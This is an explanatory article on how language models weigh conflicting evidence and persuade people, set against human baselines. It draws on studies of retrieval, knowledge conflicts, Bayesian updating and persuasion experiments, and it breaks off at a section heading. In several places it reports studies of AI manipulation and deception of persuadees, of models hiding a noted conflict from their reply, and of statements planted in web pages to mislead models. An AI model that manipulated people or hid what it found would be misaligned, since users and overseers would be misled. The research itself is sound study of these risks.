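# How well language models combine conflicting sources and persuade people, compared with humans

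## The task, the human comparison and how each is measured

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text from a large collection of writing. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions, a stage called post-training. People ask models like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about matters on which the published evidence conflicts, such as whether a treatment works, what a policy achieved, or which of two news accounts to believe. To answer well, a model has to find sources, decide how much weight to give each, draw a conclusion and explain it to someone who may disagree. Medical reviewers, policy analysts and campaigners do parts of this work for a living. Researchers have compared models with such professionals and with people who have no special skill, and the models do much better at some parts of the work than at others.

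### One question, five stages

Suppose a parent doubts that locking up pupils' phones helps, and asks a model whether the local school should try it. Three American studies bear on the question. *Do School Cellphone Bans Work?* (Prothero, 2025) reported that in one Florida district test scores and attendance improved in the second year of a ban, although suspensions rose at first, particularly among Black students. *The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026) looked at schools across the country that had adopted lockable pouches and found average effects on test scores close to zero, with modest gains in high schools and small losses in middle schools. In November 2026 a team led from Harvard analysed the scores of 3.3 million students and estimated the benefit of strict bans at one to two weeks of instruction a year, according to the Los Angeles Times in *Do school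 phone bans help students learn?* (2026).

The two pouch studies used different data. Allcott and colleagues had school averages from several thousand schools with pouches, while the Harvard team had individual students' scores from only 844 such schools (Texas Public Radio, *Do school cellphone bans work?*, 2026). It is not obvious whether the finer data or the broader sample should count for more. People also describe the same small numbers differently. Barshay (2026), in *Three studies in a row show teeny-tiny or zero academic gains*, wrote that the major American studies show remarkably little academic benefit. Thomas Kane, a co-author of the Harvard study, told Texas Public Radio that strict bans seem to stop about half of the learning loss that has continued since around 2013.

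The model first has to find these studies, and a search that stops at the 2025 article on Florida misses both pouch studies, which came out the following year. It then has to judge how far results from a single district apply to the whole country, and whether the larger sample is better evidence than the finer one. A defensible conclusion is that pouches add between zero and two weeks of learning a year, and that younger pupils may gain least. This is a synthesis, meaning an account or conclusion that combines several sources and that none of them states alone. The model then has to write up the conclusion with its figures, doubts and references. Finally, the parent reads the text and may or may not change their opinion.

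A model can do well at one stage and badly at another. A model that never found the study by Allcott and colleagues could still write the parent a clear, well-referenced letter that wins the argument. Another could reach the right conclusion but leave it until the fourth page. Even a careful test of the final stage therefore cannot replace tests of the earlier ones. The problem is worst with a research agent, a language model that plans, searches, reads and writes a cited report with little human help, because the reader sees only the finished report.

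### What a model has learned and what it reads

A model can draw on what it learned about phone bans in training or on text supplied with the question. During training, the text it processes adjusts its parameters, the numerical values that determine its output. These values stay fixed once training ends, and the knowledge they hold may be incomplete, wrong or out of date, as *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains. Anything newer has to be supplied with the question, usually through retrieval-augmented generation. A program splits a collection of documents into passages and indexes them. A search component then finds passages that match the question by shared words or similar meaning, and the system gives them to the model along with the question. The model uses both to write its answer, but its parameters do not change, so the passages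 are not available in the next conversation unless the system keeps a separate store of notes.

A model's context is everything it can refer to while it writes, including its own answer. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's technical documentation, compares this to working memory. Several of Anthropic's models accept up to a million tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but accuracy and recall fall as the amount of text grows. So even if every study on phone bans fits in the context, the model may not use them all. Who runs the search also matters. In a traditional system the designer fixes in advance when retrieval happens, whereas in an agent, as Tang and colleagues describe it, the model chooses whether to search, what to look for and how often. An agent that stops after the first plausible result may miss that sources disagree.

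The parent and the model each start with a prior, which is the set of probabilities they give to the possible answers before seeing new evidence. The parent might put 70% on "no effect on grades", 25% on a small gain and 5% on a large one. The model's nearest counterpart to these probabilities is how likely it is to give each answer when it has no documents to read. The wording of the question can also influence the model's answer. If the parent adds "it makes no difference, does it?", the parent has given the model a candidate answer, which is an answer that a document, tool, user or other model proposes to it.

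A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between sources, or between a source and what the model learned in training. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives an example from football. Argentina's men were world champions from 2022 until they lost the 2026 final to Spain, so a model trained before that final has learned a fact that is now out of date. If a report of the final is placed in the model's context, it contradicts the model's memory. Researchers call this a context-memory conflict. In an inter-context conflict, two documents contradict each other, as the two pouch studies seem to. An intra-memory conflict occurs when a model with no documents gives different answers to the same question worded in different ways.

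No simple rule settles a conflict between a document and a model's memory. The model should believe the report of the final, but not a false statement that somebody has planted in a web page to mislead it. Fouilhé and colleagues note that developers want both behaviours from the same system. A model that always trusted the document would accept the planted statement, and one that always trusted its training would reject the report of the final.

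### Persuasion and manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), uses "persuasion" for any influence that aims to change a person's belief or behaviour. Rational persuasion is persuasion through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, which the listener remains free to examine and reject. Manipulation gets around the listener's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a known bias or misrepresenting the facts, and deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion differs from all of these because it forcibly restricts a person's options. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" more narrowly, to mean giving people reasons they can inspect, which excludes manipulation. The broad sense is more useful for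 reading experiments, since most of them measure only whether an opinion changed.

The boundary is hard to draw in practice, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation. In the phone example, a model that invents a study to persuade the parent has clearly deceived them. A model that accurately quotes the Harvard result but omits the near-zero average has said nothing false, but it has withheld what the parent would need to judge the evidence. Akbulut and colleagues therefore separately measure how often a model uses manipulative techniques and how much people's beliefs and behaviour change. They call the second measure persuasive efficacy rather than manipulative efficacy because they can't tell from a change in belief which kind of influence produced it.

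Two terms come up in most attempts to explain such changes. Claim density is the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. Personalisation is adapting a message to what the persuader knows about the recipient, such as telling this parent about pupils the same age as their child.

### Human baselines

A human baseline is the group of people researchers compare a model with. A claim that a model is "better than humans" means little unless the reader knows who those people were, how they prepared, what they were paid and how much time they had.

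Crowd workers, people who take on short paid tasks through an online platform, are the least expert comparison group. *GAIN* (2026), a benchmark of decisions in which a workplace rule conflicts with a goal, uses 8,400 decisions from crowd workers, seven for each of 1,200 scenarios. The workers had job experience and received the same instructions as the models, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed hidden attention checks. The results fairly represent what attentive adults do without special preparation, but they cannot show what an expert would do.

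Paying people for correct answers makes some difference to their accuracy. *ChatBench* (2025) reports two pilot studies in which people answered mathematics questions alone and with a chatbot, and only one of the studies paid for correct answers. Average accuracy was higher with payment in 19 of 27 combinations of question set, model and answer format, where chance alone would give 13 or 14. The paper describes the improvement as small, and 19 of 27 is weaker evidence than it looks because the combinations overlap.

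*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design and interpret experiments, has a much stronger baseline. Its 24 researchers had experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The organisers paid each researcher to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two researchers attempted each task, under the same limits on time and computing power and with the same AI model to write their code. The best human attempt became the baseline, so if two experts score 50 and 70, a model that scores 65 beats their average but falls short of the baseline.

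For persuasion, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covered most of the range of human comparison groups in one series of experiments. The 132 ordinary crowd workers earned £12 an hour and were not told the topics in advance. Another 87 people had done best in a four-round persuasion tournament that began with 1,154 entrants. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, helped choose the topics, had three weeks' notice and about eight paid hours of research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The conditions still did not resemble ordinary working life. The organisers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human messages, which may also have slowed people who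 would normally paste in prepared answers.

One-sentence summaries of results omit much of this detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, states that developers should disclose the number of people, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and any difference between their test and the model's. The list is just as useful for evidence synthesis and persuasion. It doesn't specify which baseline to use, because that depends on the question. A win over world champions supports a claim about the limits of human skill. But the parent's realistic alternative to the model is a newspaper article or a chat with the head teacher, and the model could be a better source than either even if it lost to every champion.

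### Three kinds of score

When a question has a known answer, researchers measure how often the model gives it. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compiles 5,781 cases in which documents disagree. Some cases have a correct answer because one document is out of date or contains misinformation or faulty reasoning. GPT-5, a 2025 model, was right in 68% of the cases with an out-of-date document.

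The remaining cases in that collection have no single right answer, because the documents express different viewpoints, go into different levels of detail or describe different things that share a name. A good response covers all of them. Yang and colleagues scored these summaries by how evenly they drew on the documents. They estimated how much each document contributed to the summary's wording, then measured how unequal the contributions were, from 0 for perfectly even to 1 for total reliance on one document. To check the measure, they asked two people to judge how balanced a sample of summaries was. The two people agreed with each other only moderately, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The automatic score agreed with each of them about as well, at 0.50 and 0.52.

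For longer texts, researchers mostly use rubrics or preference judgments. A rubric is a list of specific criteria that a judge uses to score a report. For the phone question, the criteria might be that the answer gives the estimate of one to two weeks, mentions the losses in middle schools and doesn't treat one Florida district as the whole country. In a preference judgment, a reader sees two answers and picks the better one. A rubric reveals only the omissions its writer anticipated, while a preference judgment reflects the whole text, including its length and polish. The scorer is often a model judge, a language model that scores the output of other models, which saves a lot of money but introduces its own errors.

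Researchers measure persuasion differently, by how much a persuader changes the attitude of another person, the persuadee. In an invented example, 200 parents rate their agreement with "schools should lock phones away" from 0 to 100. Researchers randomly assign half of them to discuss the statement with a persuader and the other half, the control group, to chat about something unrelated. All 200 then rate the statement again.

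| Group | Mean before | Mean after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked with the persuader | 40 | 50 | +10 |
| Control | 40 | 41 | +1 |

The persuasive effect is the treated group's average attitude rating after the conversation minus the control group's, which is 50 − 41 = 9 percentage points. The treated group's raw change of 10 points would overstate the effect, because ratings also rose by one point among parents who heard no argument. The effect is an average, so it does not mean that 9% of parents changed sides. Every parent could have moved by nine points, or one in ten could have moved by ninety and the rest not at all.

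Random groups rarely start with exactly the same average rating. If the control parents had begun at 44 and ended at 45, the gap afterwards would be only 5 points, though the persuader had done just as well. Researchers correct for this using the ratings from before the conversation. If b is how many points higher a person tends to finish for each point higher they started, the adjusted effect is (50 − 45) − b × (40 − 44), which is 8.6 when b is 0.9. Hackenburg and colleagues fit a model of this kind that also accounts for the topic, how many conversations the persuadee has already had, and the fact that some persuaders and persuadees appear many times.

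The size of an effect also depends on what the control group did. Hackenburg and colleagues had their control group chat with an AI about a neutral, non-political subject, so the effect includes the persuasive conversation's full influence. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards that favoured one side, so they measured what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. An effect of 5 points in the second design could therefore reflect a stronger persuader than an effect of 9 points in the first.

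### An early attempt: Project Debater

IBM's Project Debater, begun in 2012, attempted nearly the whole sequence from search to persuasion. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes a chain of separate components that searched about 400 million newspaper articles for claims and evidence, added general arguments from a prepared store, matched rebuttals to the opponent's speech and arranged the selected material into speeches. In February 2019 the system argued in public for subsidising preschools against Harish Natarajan, a former finalist at the world universities championship. Between votes taken before and after the debate, support for subsidies fell from 79% to 62% and opposition rose from 13% to 30%. The vote was a poor measure of skill, because the machine could win over at most 21% of the audience, while Natarajan could win over up to 87%. Far more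 listeners said that the machine had added to their knowledge than said so of Natarajan. In a more careful test, crowd workers rated opening speeches on 78 topics without knowing who or what had produced them. Project Debater scored above every other automatic system and significantly below human experts. Slonim and colleagues concluded that "humans still prevail" in debate, but Hackenburg and colleagues later found general-purpose models more persuasive than championship debaters in text conversations.

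## How a model combines new evidence with what it already believes

Suppose someone asks a model for 4 × 28 + 15 and adds that a calculator showed 137. The correct answer is 127. The model can use 137, reject it or redo the sum, and its choice depends partly on training, which has already made some answers more probable than others. The same is true when a model reads a report of the 2026 World Cup final, or a parent's hint that phone bans make no difference.

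Early research on conflicts between a source and a model's training mostly measured how often models followed the source, and the results varied widely. In 2021 Longpre and colleagues replaced the answer in a passage with another name, and models kept the answer from their training 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) gave models fluent passages supporting a false answer, and the models followed them 96% of the time. When Chen and colleagues (2022) supplied 50 to 100 passages at once, fewer than 3.6% of answers came from memory. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares these results and attributes the differences to the quality and quantity of the evidence. Yu and colleagues (2023) found network components that promote either the remembered answer or the document's, but Fouilhé and colleagues recount later work showing that these components can swap roles when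 the conflict changes slightly. According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), models are hardest to persuade about facts that change over time or that people dispute, which is often where a fresh document is most useful.

### The evidence-integration law

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how far a message shifts a model's probabilities, not only which side wins. Let q be the probability that the model gives an answer before the message arrives, and p the probability afterwards. The message proposes a candidate answer v, and y is a rival answer. The law is:

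ln[p(v) / p(y)] = (1 + a) × ln[q(v) / q(y)] + tilt

The ratio q(v)/q(y) is the prior odds of the candidate against its rival, and "ln" is the natural logarithm, which turns multiplication into addition. The factor 1 + a is the prior weight, which measures how much of its initial preference the model carries into the final answer, with one meaning all of it and zero meaning none. The tilt is how much the message itself shifts the model toward the candidate. It depends on who appears to have sent the message, how they worded it, how well the model could have solved the problem alone, and whether any check the model makes affects its answer.

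A reasoner who follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, gives the prior a weight of exactly one. The rule multiplies the prior odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the message if v is right divided by its probability if y is right. In logarithms, the rule adds the log of the likelihood ratio to the prior log-odds. The likelihood ratio describes only the source, so the reader's prior enters the calculation once. A weight of two would count the prior twice, and a weight below one would discard part of it.

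The sum above gives an illustrative example. Say the model starts with a probability of 0.1 for 137 and 0.6 for 127, and the calculator's report has a tilt of 3. The prior odds of 137 are 1 to 6, and the logarithm of that is −1.79. With a weight of one, the final log-odds are −1.79 + 3 = 1.21, which is about 3.3 to 1 in favour of 137. With a weight of 0.4 they are 0.4 × −1.79 + 3 = 2.28, or about 9.8 to 1. The message is identical, but the odds end up almost three times as high because the model has discounted its own doubts. If 137 had started ahead instead, the same discount would have lowered the final odds:

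| Prior weight | Final odds if the candidate starts behind (0.1 against 0.6) | Final odds if it starts ahead (0.6 against 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Bayesian) | 3.3 to 1 | 121 to 1 |
| 0.4 | 9.8 to 1 | 41 to 1 |
| 0 | 20 to 1 | 20 to 1 |

A Bayesian could arrive at a tilt of 3 if the calculator is right 80% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over five wrong answers. If 137 is right, the calculator shows it with probability 0.8. If 127 is right, it shows 137 with probability 0.2 ÷ 5 = 0.04. The calculator is therefore 20 times as likely to show 137 if 137 is right as it is if 127 is right, and ln 20 is about 3. But if half of the calculator's errors on this sum came out as 137, the ratio would drop to 8 and the final odds to 1.3 to 1. How far to trust an answer therefore depends on which mistakes the source makes as well as how often it is right.

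### Measuring the prior weight

Kawada and Kellis ran more than ten million trials on twelve models from the Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families, with roughly 3 to 70 billion parameters. The trials covered eight kinds of problem: arithmetic, word problems, linear equations, logic puzzles, physics, DNA sequences, quantum mechanics and genetics. They did not include any leading commercial models. Anyone can download the parameters of the models tested, so the researchers could read exact probabilities and intervene inside the networks.

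Each problem appeared in three tasks. In the generation task, the model had to solve the problem without a hint. In the checking task, it judged whether a proposed answer was right. In the use task, it had to solve the problem after a user or a software tool proposed an answer.

To find the prior weight, the researchers proposed several wrong answers to the same sum, one per trial, and measured each one's log-odds relative to the correct answer before and after proposing it. If the log-odds of two wrong answers differ by 5 before and by 2 after, the weight is 0.4. The relationship between the log-odds before and after was close to a straight line, as the law predicts. The law is only approximate for answers that weren't proposed, because proposing a number such as 137 also raises the probability of nearby numbers, sometimes including the correct one.

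Every model gave its prior too little weight. In the nine models that did arithmetic, the weight ranged from 0.20 in Qwen3-4B to about 0.65 in Llama-3.3-70B. All nine gave their prior less weight when the new number came from a tool than when it came from a user, and Gemma-4-E4B ignored its prior when the number came from a tool. The weight also varied by task, falling in Llama-3.3-70B from 0.64 on arithmetic to 0.17 on logic puzzles.

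Giving the prior too little weight violates Bayes' rule, but it does not always make the answer worse. The Bayesian benchmark takes the model's initial probabilities as given, and these were often inaccurate. In one comparison, models initially gave their most common wrong answer a higher probability than the correct answer on 77 to 96% of the sums, depending on the model. Discounting such a prior can help if the source is right. In the worst cases, however, it made Llama-3.1-8B 21 percentage points less accurate than a Bayesian reasoner starting from the same prior, and Gemma-4-31B 26 points less accurate.

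Other tests also find that models depart from Bayes' rule, though their results differ on how far. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) concludes that models generally violate the rule when they update on text in their context, but that models with suitable tools could already make complex updates. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), large models' estimates correlated moderately with the Bayesian answer, and the deviations persisted even when the prompt told the models to follow the rule.

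### Answers the model already half-believes

The models discounted their priors but did not ignore them. As the table of odds shows, if the prior has any weight above zero, a model is more likely to accept a message that proposes something the model already finds plausible.

Kawada and Kellis tested whether models accept a wrong answer more readily when it matches their own typical mistake. They collected 48 unaided answers to each sum from each model and picked out the most common wrong one. They compared it with wrong answers that the model had not produced but that were about as far from the truth. Gemma-4-31B accepted its typical mistake 65% of the time and the other wrong answers 6% of the time. The two 70-billion-parameter Llama models accepted their typical mistakes 99% of the time and the other wrong answers 63 to 66% of the time. All nine models accepted their typical mistakes more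 often, although the difference was small in Qwen3-4B, which accepted nearly everything.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) gave a model wrong answers to 1,929 questions and let it revise them. The model changed 99% of the answers that belonged to a different question, 93% of those that were on topic but clearly wrong, and only 75% of the plausible ones.

Two sources with the same error rate can therefore do different amounts of harm. A calculator that fails at random produces many numbers to which the model assigns low probability, and the model is more likely to reject these. A second model trained on similar text may make the same mistakes as the first, and the first is least likely to reject those. So developers who test a system with arbitrary wrong values will underestimate the danger.

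### Help on hard problems and harm on easy ones

The value of a hint also depends on how well the model would have done without it. On sums that the models almost never solved alone, a hint that was off by one raised the share of correct answers from 0.4% to 15.6%, probably because a near miss also makes neighbouring numbers more probable, including the correct one. On sums that the models usually solved, the same kind of hint cut the share of correct answers from 76% to 22%, and on sums they had always solved, the share fell to 41%. For eight of the nine models, near misses switched from helpful to harmful at a single level of unaided accuracy, which was between 16% and 47% depending on the model. These results mainly compare hard and easy problems for the same model, so a model that is strong overall can still gain from a poor source on a problem it finds hard.

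Kawada and Kellis express this as the reliability that a source must exceed to be worth consulting. If G is the model's accuracy alone, P⁺ its accuracy after a correct hint and P⁻ its accuracy after a wrong one, the threshold is (G − P⁻) / (P⁺ − P⁻). In an invented example, if a model scores 60% alone, 95% after correct hints and 20% after wrong ones, a source is worth consulting if it is right more than 53% of the time. If the figures on a harder problem are 10%, 85% and 5%, a source that is right 7% of the time is worth consulting.

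Neither always nor never consulting a source was best at every level of difficulty. But when the source was right 80% of the time and otherwise off by one, all nine models did better by always consulting it than by never doing so. Compared with choosing correctly on each problem whether to consult the source, always consulting it lowered accuracy by at most 9.5 percentage points, and never consulting it lowered accuracy by 18 to 35. The risk of being misled is therefore not a good reason to deny a model access to a fairly reliable source.

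### Several messages in a row

The law also predicts that when messages arrive one after another, the model discounts its earlier beliefs with each new message, including the effect of previous messages. Suppose a model starts undecided between A and B, has a weight of 0.4, and reads a message for A and then one for B, each with a tilt of 3. A Bayesian would still be undecided if the messages were independent. For this model the log-odds of A are 0.4 × 3 − 3 = −1.8, so it ends up favouring B by 6 to 1 only because B came last.

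In the arithmetic trials, later messages carried more weight than earlier ones, although the effect was smaller than predicted. A second message that agreed with the first added less than the first had. An exact repeat added much less still, which is sensible because repeating a claim supplies no new evidence. These results suggest that the order in which a search returns studies could affect a model's conclusion on a question like the one about phone bans. But Kawada and Kellis tested sequences of messages only on sums, and the messages were short.

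### Rejecting an answer and using it anyway

A model that can recognise a wrong answer should not use it. Kawada and Kellis tested this with logic puzzles in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that every clause in a list is true. Finding a solution can be hard, but checking one only requires going through the clauses.

In about three million use trials, all twelve models adopted invalid solutions 93 to 100% of the time. When asked to judge 2,287 of these solutions, with room to show their working, eleven of the models rejected 90 to 100% of them, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 73%. Rejecting a solution made almost no difference to whether a model used it. For example, Qwen3-32B rejected every invalid solution when asked to judge them, but still adopted all of them in the use trials.

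The test conditions may have exaggerated this gap. The researchers had switched off the models' built-in reasoning, and the use task required an answer with no working, whereas the checker could write up to 4,096 tokens. A person who had to reply instantly might also repeat a number that a minute's thought would rule out. When the tool supplied the solution, the prompt had told the model to use the tool, so the model was partly following instructions when it adopted the output. Those instructions can't be the whole explanation, because Ministral-3B still adopted 99% of invalid solutions that came from a user. The checkers that could show their working also saw only invalid solutions, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. However, a separate test of single clauses suggests that eleven of the twelve models had some ability to check.

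The physics and DNA problems are a better test of the gap, because the checkers there saw both right and wrong answers. These four cases from Kawada and Kellis show how much the result varies:

| Model and problem | Right answers accepted by the checker | Wrong answers rejected by the checker | Rejected answers adopted in the use task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, heat exchange | 91% | 100% | 97.5% |
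| Gemma-4-31B, heat exchange | 100% | 100% | 59.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, finding a gene-like stretch of DNA | 50% | 40% | 99.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B, writing the opposite DNA strand | 80% | 59% | 10.5% |

Llama's 99.4% is the highest rate in these problems but the least informative, because its checker did no better than chance there, so ignoring its verdicts did no harm. Qwen3-14B's result is much stronger evidence, because its checker was nearly always right and the model still adopted almost everything it had rejected. The gap was smallest for the DNA task in which a model can compare the two strands letter by letter. In genetics, Gemma-4-31B judged every answer correctly and adopted only 18% of the wrong ones. The gap is therefore common but not universal, and models with better checkers tended to adopt fewer of the answers they had rejected.

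Ordinary questions about text produce a similar gap. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) tested four models with 2 to 26 billion parameters and found that they objected to an unsupported premise 8 to 30 percentage points less often when they could use it to reach an answer. For example, when asked how many settlements the Normans controlled, a model replied that the passage did not say. When told that there were 12 settlements of 400 people each and asked for the total population, it calculated 4,800. Some of this may be reasonable, since users sometimes want to know what follows from an assumption. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), models also challenged false statements more when the user asked them to verify something than when the user wanted information. A model asked to summarise a document may therefore scrutinise the document's claims less than one asked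 whether they are true.

### What happens inside the network

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates an internal state for every token. Kawada and Kellis replaced parts of this state in Llama-3.1-8B with the state from a run whose prompt contained a different number, and recorded how the answer changed. In the early layers, the proposed number influenced the answer from its own position in the prompt. By 79% of the way through the stack (81% in Qwen3-8B), most of that influence had moved to the position where the model writes its answer. The message promoted the proposed number nine times as strongly as it suppressed the correct one. When the researchers attributed the same number to an unrelated problem, Llama's acceptance rate fell from 86% to 33%, so the number's presence in the prompt explains only part of the effect.

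Llama-3.1-8B had information about whether a number passed a simple arithmetic check but did not use it to choose an answer. The check looks at the last digit: 4 × 28 + 15 must end in 7, so 138 cannot be right, although 137 passes and is also wrong. The researchers found an internal signal that distinguishes numbers that pass this check from numbers that fail, and it was at least as easy to read in Llama as in Gemma-4-E4B. Strengthening the signal in Gemma raised its acceptance of the proposed number from 37% to 53%, but doing the same in Llama changed almost nothing.

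Llama's statements about the proposed number were also a poor guide to its choice. Before answering, it labelled the number correct in 58 of 60 problems. The researchers then altered its internal state so that it gave a different answer every time, and afterwards it labelled the number incorrect in all 60. They could change the answers without altering the part of the state that maps most readily onto words. However, this separation depends on how the state is divided, and another method found that both parts influenced the answer.

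### Whether longer reasoning closes the gap

Kawada and Kellis also ran use trials that allowed up to 4,096 tokens of working. Ten of the twelve models typically wrote 33 tokens or fewer, but Gemma-4-31B wrote more. On electrical circuits, it adopted 93% of wrong answers when it had to reply at once, 45% when its working was in the shortest third and 21% when it was in the longest third. The model chose how much to write, so the last two figures don't prove that writing more helped. In 54 of the 196 cases where it still adopted the wrong answer after working, its working contained the correct values. Working could also make checking worse. On one DNA task, Qwen3-32B lost 78% of the correct rejections it had made when answering in a single word.

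Longer reasoning can entrench a mistake as well as correct it. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes an example in which gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, began unsure of a fact and grew more confident as it wrote, without finding any new information. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that extra material in the context made models reason for less time and check their work less often. Inserting an instruction to check everything again recovered some of the lost accuracy. A research agent may therefore check its work less as it fills its context with documents, even though it has more to check.

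There is less evidence on leading commercial models. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) gave GPT, Claude, Gemini and open-weight models documents that contradicted their training. On all but one question set, the models usually adopted the document's answer. GPT and Claude kept their own answers most often, and obviously false claims persuaded the models least. Gemini and two open-weight models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the reply.

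Kawada and Kellis recommend that when a system needs a check, the result of that check should reliably control what happens next. A developer could run the check as a separate step and have ordinary software discard any answer that fails. The checker should preferably be a different model from the one that produced the answer. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of medical image questions, models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, even though the researchers hid where each answer came from.

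## How models and people choose between sources that disagree

When documents contradict each other, a reader has to decide how much to believe each one, and then whether to mention the disagreement. Models and people make mistakes at both steps, and some of the mistakes are similar.

### What a careful reader checks

The parent's search on phone bans might also turn up an old blog post and five newspaper articles. A careful reader would check who made each claim and how often they have been right before. The reader would also check the date, because a newer study may cover schools that an older one could not, and the method, because a before-and-after comparison in one district gives little evidence about the whole country. They would ask whether the sources gathered their information separately. They should not give a claim more weight just because it appears often or near the top of the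 results.

Whether two sources are independent has to be judged separately for each claim. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) points out that two articles can share a measurement for one claim and have separate evidence for another. For example, two newspapers might both take their test-score figures from the Harvard team but interview different head teachers about behaviour.

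Suppose all five newspapers report that attendance rose at a local school after it banned phones. Suppose also that a reporter who checks such a claim is right 80% of the time, and that the parent began undecided. One report makes the odds 4 to 1 that the claim is true. If five reporters had checked separately, the odds would be 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 1,024 to 1. But if one reporter checked and the other four newspapers copied the article, the odds are still 4 to 1, because the copies would have appeared whether or not the original was right. A parent who treated all five articles as separate checks would be 99.9% sure of the claim, when the evidence supports being only 80% sure.

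Many sources are only partly independent. According to *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), when numerical estimates have equally large, normally distributed errors, n reports are worth n / [1 + ρ(n − 1)] independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.5, five reports are worth 1.7 independent ones and fifty are worth just under two.

Copying is common in the news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. The true share is probably higher, because the sample left out many of the near-copies. Most of the matching pairs they examined came from a news agency, newspapers with the same owner, or syndication.

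### Which cues change a model's choice

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios. In one, a trusted record gives the location of a reference binder at 10:00. Later, one observer reports it in the upper cabinet and another in the lower one. The model has to choose which location the evidence better supports for the binder at 14:00.

The researchers changed one cue at a time. An observer had been right in either seven or four of eight earlier cases, and the evidence showed either all or part of the label that identified the object. Two reports came either from separate observations or from one observation that two messengers passed on. The researchers also varied the time of the observation, the order of the reports in the prompt, and whether a report appeared more than once. In separate requests, they asked the models to identify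 the cues, for instance by naming the observer with the better record.

The table shows results for eight of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. Apart from the first column of figures, each number is the change, in percentage points, in how often a model chose a given answer. For track record, 100 means the model always followed the better observer. For text order, a negative number means the model favoured the report that came last.

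| Model | Identified the better record | Track record | Separate observations | Time of observation | Text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 99.8 | −0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 44.2 | −8.2 |
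| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 75.8% | 0.4 | 22.7 | 17.0 | 39.4 |

The other five were four more Qwen models and a smaller InternVL model. The two smallest Qwen models gave a valid answer less than half the time, so their results mean little. The clarity of the evidence had a small effect, at most 15 points.

Qwen3.8-27B almost always identified which observer had the better record, but its choices did not reflect that record. This resembles the earlier finding that models adopt answers they can recognise as wrong. Zhang and colleagues set no correct answer for these choices. Still, an observer who is right in four cases out of eight is no better than a coin toss, so ignoring one who is right in seven is hard to defend.

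No model was best on every cue. GPT-5.4 relied most on whether observations were separate and little on track records, while GPT-6 Sol did the reverse. This pattern depended on how the evidence was arranged. In another test, GPT-6 Sol's choices shifted by 42 points depending on whether two messengers passed on the same observation or separate ones. Repeating a report shifted the choices of GPT-5.4 and Grok by less than 3 points, but shifted Claude Opus 4.7's by 17 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 23 points in the opposite direction. When a trusted record settled the question, all eight models in the table were right at least 96% of the time.

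Zhang and colleagues then tried to change how three Qwen models used the cues. Restating the facts just before the question raised the effect of track record in Qwen3.5-27B from 1 to 26 points. Organising the same facts by source made no clear difference, but adding a general rule about how to weigh evidence raised the effect to 64 points. The same steps barely affected how Qwen3.5-9B used track records, although the rule made it more sensitive to separate observations.

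These scenarios state each observer's past accuracy, which web pages seldom do. The Qwen and InternVL models also ran without step-by-step reasoning, while the commercial models used their providers' settings, so this difference may explain some of the gap between them.

### Relevance and reputation

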